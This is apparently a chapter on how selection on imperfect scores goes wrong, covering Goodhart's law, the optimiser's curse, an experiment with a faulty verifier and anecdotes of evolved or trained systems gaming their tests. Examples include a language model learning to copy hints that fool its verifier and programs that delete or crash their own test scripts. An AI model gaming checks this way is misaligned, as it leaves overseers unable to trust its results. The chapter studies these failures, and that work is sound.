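Many proxies have no single loophole like H but are somewhat inaccurate for every candidate. Animal breeders have a standard way to calculate what selection achieves in that case. Choosing cows for one trait also shifts any trait correlated with it, and breeders call this second shift a correlated response.

Let P be a candidate's proxy score and T its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the population's average. If P and T together follow a bell-shaped (jointly normal) distribution with correlation r, then:

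```
T  =  r × P  +  √(1 − r²) × E
```

E is the part of the true value that the proxy, P, does not predict, and it is independent of P. Suppose the selected parents average i standard deviations above the population mean on the proxy, where i is called the selection intensity. Selecting on P leaves the average of E at zero, so the parents' true value averages r × i.

When a proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with true value, the candidate with the best proxy score out of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.5 above it in true value. With 10,000 candidates, those figures rise to 3.85 and 2.3. The extra 9,900 evaluations therefore raise true value by 0.8 standard deviations, while the gap between proxy score and true value grows from 1.0 to 1.5. With a perfect measure, about ten candidates would be enough to reach a true value of 1.5, and about 60 would be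 enough to reach 2.3.

The calculation assumes full inheritance, meaning that children on average match their parents in both proxy and true value. If children inherit only half of their parents' advantage, both gains halve. In a genetic algorithm, crossover and mutation often break up good candidates, so inheritance is rarely complete.

It also assumes that the correlation is the same in each generation, although selection tends to reduce it. Among the best-scoring tenth of candidates, the correlation between proxy and true value is only about 0.29, because their proxy scores are similar and most of the remaining differences in true value come from E. The next round of selection gains less unless crossover and mutation restore the variety.

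Under these assumptions, more selection always helps, but each increase helps less. The town's result was much worse because its plans don't fit the bell-shaped model. H is a large, separate contributor to the score, and the money spent on it could have prevented injuries.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Researchers often call these failures examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms with different causes and mentions evolutionary selection as one pressure that can produce such effects.

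With bell-shaped distributions, a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a favourable error, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

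In extremal Goodhart, selection moves candidates into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. This can happen because the designer fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An example from evolutionary search is the diabetes model that scored meals larger than any in its records. *Embedded Agency* likens the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

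Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the proxy without changing the goal in the expected way. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades has not taught them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. A language model's longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length will not make answers more informative. Measure H is also an example. An injury leads to a report, which leads to a record, and H acts on the report. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary.

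Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or agents with goals of their own. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If the town paid hospitals for lower injury counts, the hospitals could stop recording minor injuries. A string of eight bits has no goals, so in the town's search only people who react to the score could cause this form of Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* counts a policy that actively manipulates its proxy as adversarial, but describes the models it studies as too weak to do so.

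### The optimiser's curse

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, and suggests using Bayesian statistics. This doesn't really contradict Manheim and Garrabrant, because a designer can estimate the size of the gap between score and truth and allow for it, even though the gap is unavoidable.

Decision analysts call the gap the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happened with the 1,000 equally good policies, whose highest prediction was about 46 injuries instead of 30. The excess is smaller if the candidates differ in quality, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation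 figures in the paper, but this pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which adjusts each estimate towards what is typical and adjusts unreliable estimates more. A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that an article on decision trees used the same kind of analysis a year after they did.

The town's 44 affordable plans prevent 19 injuries on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose one plan is estimated to prevent 40 injuries, with a standard error of 10, and another is estimated to prevent 36, with a standard error of 5. If the plans' true values follow a bell curve, the first estimate should move halfway to 19, giving 29.5, and the second only a fifth of the way, giving 32.6. The second plan is then the better choice. But if all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment moves them all by the same proportion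 and leaves their order unchanged. Tournaments would then select the same parents as before, and the only benefit would be a more accurate forecast.

Rescoring can distinguish this kind of error from a loophole. In the earlier example, the best of 100 candidates scored 2.51 on a proxy with a correlation of 0.6. If the proxy's error is random and redrawn at each evaluation, exact copies of that candidate will average 0.9 in the next generation, although their true value is still 1.5. The plan with A and H exploits a loophole, so it scores 59 every time.

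### Rare but very large errors

Selection kept improving the true value because errors that follow a bell curve are very rarely extreme. Suppose instead that the proxy is perfect for 999 candidates in 1,000, but a fault in the simulator gives the remaining one a huge bonus. The bonuses vary in size and are unrelated to true value, which follows a bell curve.

| Candidates tried | Average true value of the top scorer (standard deviations above the mean) |
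|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

The search will probably not find the fault with 100 candidates, but it almost certainly will with 10,000, and the winner is then the candidate with the biggest bonus. Cases like this are one argument for stopping a search early.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true value plus error, keep only candidates that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows.

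- If the tail of the error is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the surviving candidates grows without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of the unselected population.

In the second case, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak law, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm.

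Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is indirect evidence about the errors, because they measured only the scores. They expect that future reward models could have heavier tails.

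Both theorems on thresholds assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without that assumption. Independence limits the damage, because very strong selection on a heavy-tailed error then leaves the designer with an average candidate, which for the town would prevent 19 injuries. The plan with A and H prevents only 14, because money spent on H is not available for anything else.

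### What happens to attributes that nobody listed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this competition for resources in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another. The designer's score includes only some of the attributes.

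Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Slightly reducing one that was above its minimum would free resources that could be used on a listed attribute to raise the score, so the search could not have finished. The land-use policies that spared cropland by removing pasture are a mild example of the same trade.

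One of their illustrations is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values their sum. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, and the score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no amount can fall below zero and the service starts with low revenue and engagement:

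| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the score helps at first because revenue and engagement were too low. Later gains in the score come from moving resources away from attributes that are by then worth more than the ones receiving those resources.

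The final loss in this example is modest, but the second theorem covers losses of any size. Optimising an incomplete score will eventually push overall value below any given level, however low, provided that some unlisted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of value, the possible states with at least that value form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. For example, it holds if the value each attribute adds per unit of resources falls towards zero, the attributes' values and resource requirements simply add up, and the resources needed for one more unit of any attribute do not approach zero.

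The result doesn't depend on the search method, so it would cover a genetic algorithm. But it assumes that the search eventually reaches the best possible score, and a search that runs out of time might stop near the midpoint of the table. The model also assumes that, at the limit, improving one attribute always requires worsening another. If a safer junction is also quieter, selecting only for fewer injuries may also reduce noise. The theorem is therefore most worrying for attributes that can get very bad and can be protected only by giving up something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove it only for a score that nobody updates.

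### An experiment with a faulty verifier

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports both a system's score on a flawed check and its actual correctness as it learned from that check. The study used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single policy after each round of trials instead of breeding a population, so its results apply to genetic algorithms only by analogy.

The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier, an automatic check, looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the correct two digits but was wrong earlier, so the verifier would accept a copy of it. The team first trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement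 learning from this starting point, five times over:

| On test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of accepted ones | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs changed in the same directions, and so did runs that started from a different mixture. The verifier gave correct answers and copied hints the same reward, so the reward didn't directly favour copying. Moya and colleagues attribute the shift to the way updates affect the whole network. A change that makes accepted answers more likely can increase copying more than solving, and common kinds of answers have more influence on each update.

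The simpler simulations suggest that the outcome depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose for as long as the simulation ran. The language-model experiment made copying easy by supplying the hint and training the model to use it, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

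Mutation could produce a similar result in a genetic algorithm, even if copiers and solvers always got the same score. If mutation ruined 20% of the solvers' children but only 5% of the copiers', because copying is simpler, the ratio of copiers to solvers would grow by about 19% each generation. Starting from equal numbers, copiers would make up 97% of the working candidates after 20 generations.

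Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor using only the training records can detect the problem, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Likewise, the town's records would show 59 fewer injuries whether or not H prevented any. Independent information can help. When the team checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2% correctness with an average of 72 checks per run.

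### Whether an evolved policy pursues its score

The plan with A and H is only a list of purchases, so it has no aim. For a policy that acts and responds to its surroundings, people disagree about whether selecting on a quantity produces a policy that pursues it.

Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, argues against assuming that selection on a score produces systems that care about the score. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced by giving them desires that usually led to children, such as the desire for sex. People still have that desire when they use contraception. Similarly, selection on a score preserves whatever behaviour raised the score in the past, and that behaviour need not include caring about the score.

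Halberstadt applies this to a language model that is scored on predicting text. A very capable model could in theory improve its score by hacking the internet to make all text identical. But a clumsy attempt would not improve its predictions, so training could not gradually reinforce the habit. The situation resembles the trap function, where the best string is out of reach because every step towards it lowers the score. The lack of a gradual path makes a model less likely to pursue the score directly, but does not rule it out.

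Halberstadt thinks that even a perfect cost function might not produce a policy with the intended aim, and that efforts to align AI by writing one are therefore likely to fail.

Others think the comparison with natural selection is misleading. The traits that natural selection favoured changed with the environment. In England it favoured dark moths while soot covered the trees and pale ones again when the air cleared. Early animals also could not represent the number of their descendants, so they could not have aimed at it. A designer, by contrast, can choose a criterion that the policy can detect and keep it for the whole search. On this view, selecting a robot for reaching a door is more like selecting people for looking after their children, which most parents still want to do.

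A fixed criterion still can't distinguish between policies that behave identically in every test. Suppose the door in the parcel robot's simulator always has a lamp above it. A controller that heads for doors and one that heads for lamps get the same score, so selection doesn't favor either. Only moving the lamp would reveal the difference. Replying to Halberstadt, Carl Shulman pointed to experiments in which learned systems had failed in this general way.

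Another reply to Halberstadt was that a policy with some other aim is not necessarily safer, because its aim is harder for people to see. Halberstadt answered that the desires evolution gave humans are fairly weak, since few people would try to take over the world to have more sex, but conceded that this might be due to chance.

Neither side can settle the matter by examining the cost function, because the same function produced both the lamp-seeker and the door-seeker. More varied tests help the second side's case, since each new arrangement of lamps and doors removes some policies that only appeared to pursue the goal, but designers can vary only the cues they have thought of.

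## Unintended solutions in evolutionary experiments

People who run evolutionary searches have many examples of unintended solutions, which for a long time they shared mainly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the researchers involved. Some describe evolved designs that were better than anyone expected, or that resembled something in nature. The others describe candidates that scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

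These failures have different causes. The cost function may leave out part of the goal, or the designer may have omitted a constraint that every candidate should satisfy. The evaluator may return wrong scores for some candidates, or the tests may share a pattern that makes them easier than the real task. A designer who misidentifies the cause may change something that was working.

### Measures that left out part of the goal

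In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could move themselves over land, and scored each one by its average horizontal speed during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which also turned somersaults to travel further. A 10-metre tower that topples moves its centre about 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds, and a taller tower scores higher. The score didn't distinguish between speed from moving limbs and speed from falling. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began.

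Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This generally produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower would score zero. Some creatures were now extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as before. When he watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

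Each of these scores tracks a single point on the creature, but in a jump the whole body leaves the ground. A score based on the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment would give the tower nothing and the pole very little. Krcah had seen only the tower when he wrote the second score, which did exclude it, and the remaining flaw is easy to see only in hindsight.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

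Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a lens system. An earlier study, with a different kind of algorithm, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design outperformed them by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. It met all the formal requirements, which evidently did not include a sensible limit on thickness. Lehman and colleagues don't report a fix, although a maximum thickness would exclude this design.

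Some missing constraints can be much harder to specify than a single number, such as a limit on thickness. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to work out the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each possible layout by a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The search found layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of angular rocks that an expert said would not be acceptable to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". Excluding these layouts would require a rule for what real rock looks like, which the expert did not need in order to recognise that they were impossible.

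Lehman and colleagues think that experts leave out limits like these because the solutions the limits would rule out seem too ridiculous to mention. A human designer wouldn't propose a 20-metre lens, so people working together don't need a rule against it.

### Faults in the evaluator

William Punch and a group of physicists looked for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They scored each arrangement by its energy, which they calculated with the physicists' well-tested model. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is physically impossible. The physicists corrected the model and the team ran the search again, but the new results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

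The cost function was correct in this case, because the physicists wanted low energy. Their model gave wrong energies for arrangements that no physicist would have thought to try, and the search went straight to them. Even thorough testing of the model on ordinary carbon structures would not have revealed the problem.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound around two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, but the simulator had one. When the force became too large for the computer to store, the stored number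 rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a force that would have wrecked the aircraft as zero and gave the controller a perfect score. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

A candidate can also influence how accurately the evaluator scores it. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that calculated each robot's movements in small time steps. To save computation, the simulator used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step. Sims had a similar problem when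 he evolved swimmers. Errors built up in his simulator during fast movements, and some creatures moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies.

Some evaluators contain faults that people have missed for decades. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert. One policy completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game kept adding points instead of moving on to the second level. The policy scored nearly a million, while the previous best was about 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on another version, didn't know about the bug.

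### Patterns in the tests

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. They presented each network with a series of objects and rewarded or punished it for eating them. In every generation, they randomly reassigned which objects were food and which were poison, so that no network could inherit the answer. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could be right every time by eating every other object, without identifying any of them. The team solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

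The networks did eat the food and avoid the poison, so neither the measure nor the evaluator was wrong. But the test series never included two foods in a row.

Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and therefore replicate faster. To study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop their replication rates from improving. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

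Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. An organism failed the test only if it replicated faster than its parent, so one that didn't replicate during the test passed, however fast it replicated elsewhere.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally dropped the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates in the normal environment and removed any organism about to out-replicate its ancestors.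 This worked because organisms no longer had to pass a test before they could spread.

It is sometimes unclear whether exploiting the test conditions counts as a failure. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on that chip's manufacturing quirks. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution. A designer who wanted to put the circuit in thousands of devices would have considered it a failure, and would have needed to test on several chips at several temperatures.

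### Programs that grew without improving

Early researchers in genetic programming, which applies evolution to computer programs, encountered a problem with a different source from the others in the collection. Their programs kept getting longer until the search became extremely slow. The researchers could remove much of the code without changing what the programs did.

The junk code didn't raise a program's own score, but random changes often hit it instead of working code, so programs with more junk had more undamaged offspring. Copied hints would spread faster than real solutions in the same way if mutation damaged them less often. This could happen even with a perfect measure, a perfect evaluator and varied tests.

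### Three failures of GenProg

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. The user supplies a set of tests, at least one of which the software fails. GenProg breeds altered versions of the program and scores each by the number of tests it passes. If a version passes every test, GenProg offers it as a patch. Passing the tests is a proxy for the intended objective, a correct program.

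Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests were incomplete because they did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Given 3, 1, 2, a program could also pass by returning 1, 1, 1.

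Another experiment used a stricter measure, which compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, so every other program got a perfect score too, and selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones. To prevent this, the researchers needed to keep the files where the programs couldn't reach them or treat a missing file as a failure, since an even stricter comparison would not have helped.

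In a third project, the cost function limited each program's processor time so that none would run forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Processor time was a proxy for how long the user would have to wait, and a limit on elapsed time would have excluded these programs.

The stories of the empty list and the sleeping programs come from *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote talk by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases, changing the cost function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to programs that worked better.

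### How many of GenProg's patches were correct

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 out of 105 bugs in real software, at a cost of $8 each. Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked all 414 patches behind that figure:

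| Result of the check | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong output on the existing tests | 304 | 73% |
| Gave the right output on every test but did not correctly fix the bug | 105 | 25% |
| Correct | 5 | 1% |

The five correct patches were for two bugs, so GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs instead of 55. (Qi and colleagues consider 36 of the 105 to be deliberate changes by the software's developers, not real bugs.)

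The 304 patches in the first row passed because of faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and didn't check the image. For the programming language php, the script that ran the tests was itself written in php, and GenProg ran it using the patched version of php. A patch could therefore affect its own evaluator, as with the deleted text files, by making the test script crash, and the scoring code treated some crashes as success. Only 29 of the 196 php patches gave the right output on all the tests.

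The 105 patches in the second row passed because the tests were incomplete. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches that truly passed the tests only removed some of the program's functions. Often the only test that used the faulty feature was the one the program failed, so deleting the feature made the program pass every test. One patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another patch, for libtiff, removed a faulty safety check instead of correcting it, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code on someone else's computer.

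A human programmer with the same tests would rarely delete the feature, knowing that people want to use it. The tests were adequate for checking the work of people who already shared the goal, but they did not fully specify it.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the affected bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to exclude those as well, GenProg produced no patches.

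GenProg may have been unable to make the changes needed for correct repairs. A later repair system could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have built only three of those patches. The score also seems to have given the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unrepaired program already passed all the other tests, and a partial repair scored no higher than no repair. RSRepair, a system that tries random changes without breeding from the best candidates, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

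For comparison with GenProg, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality from a program. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs, while GenProg found them for 18. Kali's patches were correct for three bugs and GenProg's for two.

The team's count is strong evidence, even though the team was presenting its own system. For every incorrect patch, it has a test that the patch fails, and the patches it judged correct do the same thing as the developers' repairs. It also released the tests so that others could check. But the rate doesn't show how often genetic algorithms in general go wrong, because it applies to one tool on one collection of bugs with weak tests, and several patches often concern the same bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier evaluations, which judged patches by the same tests that had guided the search and so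 could not separate correct patches from ones that merely fitted the tests.

### What the anecdotes show about frequency

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of researchers in the field and chose 32 of the 90 submissions they received. Because they asked for surprising results, the collection leaves out an unknown number of experiments that went as planned. It shows many different ways experiments can go wrong, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

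Lehman and colleagues make the stronger claim that surprises in evolutionary experiments are common. They are experienced researchers and may well be right, but a selection of the best stories can't establish this. They suggest surveying researchers next, which would give a better estimate of the frequency but would still rely on self-reports.

Published papers underreport unintended solutions because researchers, by convention, report the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out the others, such as those in which towers fell over. Even a complete record of what researchers noticed would miss some failures. A 20-metre lens or a nearly perfect score at the start of a difficult problem is hard to overlook, but many of GenProg's wrong patches were less conspicuous. According to Qi and colleagues, programmers in one study worked on code containing some of these patches, and the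 study concluded that the patches were easy to maintain. It gives no sign that any of the programmers noticed the patches were wrong.

Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. It is now obvious, for example, that an empty list has nothing out of order. Readers who conclude that the researchers were careless will probably underestimate their own chance of making a similar mistake.

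Unintended solutions can be useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways of walking for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep moving if a leg broke. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into a grid by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for no foot contact would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was useful because the team wanted as many ways of moving as possible. If they had wanted a robot that could carry a tray, they would have had to rule out this gait.

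### Similar failures with other search methods

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. It is not independent of the first collection, because Lehman and Clune co-wrote both. Like the first, it is a selection of cases, so it also provides no estimate of how often unintended solutions occur.

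The paper's main contribution is evidence that these failures also occur outside evolution, and many of its cases come from reinforcement learning. In one, researchers training a simulated humanoid to walk removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. The robot then fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground, much as the six-legged robot had walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning has produced exploits closely related to Sims's falling towers. Because these failures also occur without crossover and mutation, those operators can't be the cause. In both evolution and reinforcement learning, the failures involve a search for high scores and an evaluator that gives high scores to the wrong things.

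Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from parts that did not include the capacitors normally needed to set its rhythm. They rewarded circuits for producing any signal, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping steady. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. It amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were steady over the two thousandths of a second that the evaluator sampled. This worked because the measure rewarded amplifiers as well as oscillators, and every test took place in a room full of computers.

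In another experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller sometimes moved in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing. A policy like that would fail in the real game, for the same reason that a Prescriptor can fail after exploiting its Predictor.

Two of the reinforcement-learning cases involved human judges or real equipment, which the 2018 failures did not. When people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object, the hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked as if the hand was holding it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth. A controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for a different purpose. This put so much strain on the machine that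 the physicists asked the team not to do it again, and the team removed those coils from the controller's options. Like the lens, the controller broke a limit that every expert took for granted.

Dharna and colleagues divide such failures into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by a weak environment, and they admit that the distinction is fuzzy. In one case, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area in which the training system controlled them, and the game's built-in program took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing the area's boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify the failure as a weak environment. If the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the same failure would have counted as a flawed reward. The lens is similarly ambiguous, because a designer could limit its thickness or subtract points for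 every centimetre of glass. Designers can often choose between the two kinds of fix, and the better choice is usually the one that also blocks variations on the same trick.

A score that has worked so far may not keep working. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, agents had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new method achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate, but its agent had stayed on the first level. It had killed and eaten a monster called a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that made other monsters look like random characters. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code recorded a success. Earlier methods had trained on the same task without exposing the fault. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the new method found it because it explored the game more thoroughly.

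## Evolving programs and strategies with language models

Most random changes to a program break it or make no difference, which limits what a system like GenProg can achieve. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models for mutation, since a model can read a program and write a plausible improvement. The rest of the loop is still a genetic algorithm, and the designer still writes the cost function, but the model can sometimes read the code that implements it.

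### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system developed mainly at Google DeepMind. One test problem uses a grid with three positions along each axis. A cap set is a set of points in this grid with no three in a line, counting lines that leave one side and re-enter on the opposite side. In two dimensions, a cap set can hold at most four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum.

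The designer writes a skeleton program and an evaluation function, which here counts the points. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that wouldn't complete a line. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, starting from one that gives every point the same priority. The skeleton never allows three points in a line, whatever the priorities are, so breaking the rule can't raise a program's score.

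The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Choose parents.** FunSearch keeps several separate sub-populations, called islands. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short programs.
2. **Write a prompt.** It puts both programs in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. The prompt ends with the opening line of version 2.
3. **Mutate.** The language model writes version 2. Because it sees both parents, it can combine ideas from each, much as crossover does.
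4. **Score.** The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results, for example by averaging them. It discards programs that run out of time or memory or give invalid output.
5. **Replace.** From time to time, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with a copy of a leading program from a surviving island.

In a single large population, one early success could soon supply nearly all the parents. With islands, it can take over only its own island until the next replacement, which leaves time for different approaches to develop on the others.

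FunSearch needed about a million samples from the language model to produce the paper's results, so the team chose a fast model over a better but slower one. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. It also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, and these beat widely used rules. Because people can read the evolved programs, the team noticed that one program for a related problem treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, which helped them go well beyond the program's original result.

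### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole codebases. The language model proposes edits to an existing program, and the database of programs combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid. Islands periodically exchange copies of their best programs (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, 2026).

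AlphaEvolve improved algorithms for multiplying matrices that nobody had improved in over 50 years. It also raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, a Vietnamese news report. One of these numbers is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either three who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 60 to 61, which requires an arrangement of 60 guests containing neither group. It raised the other four bounds by one each.

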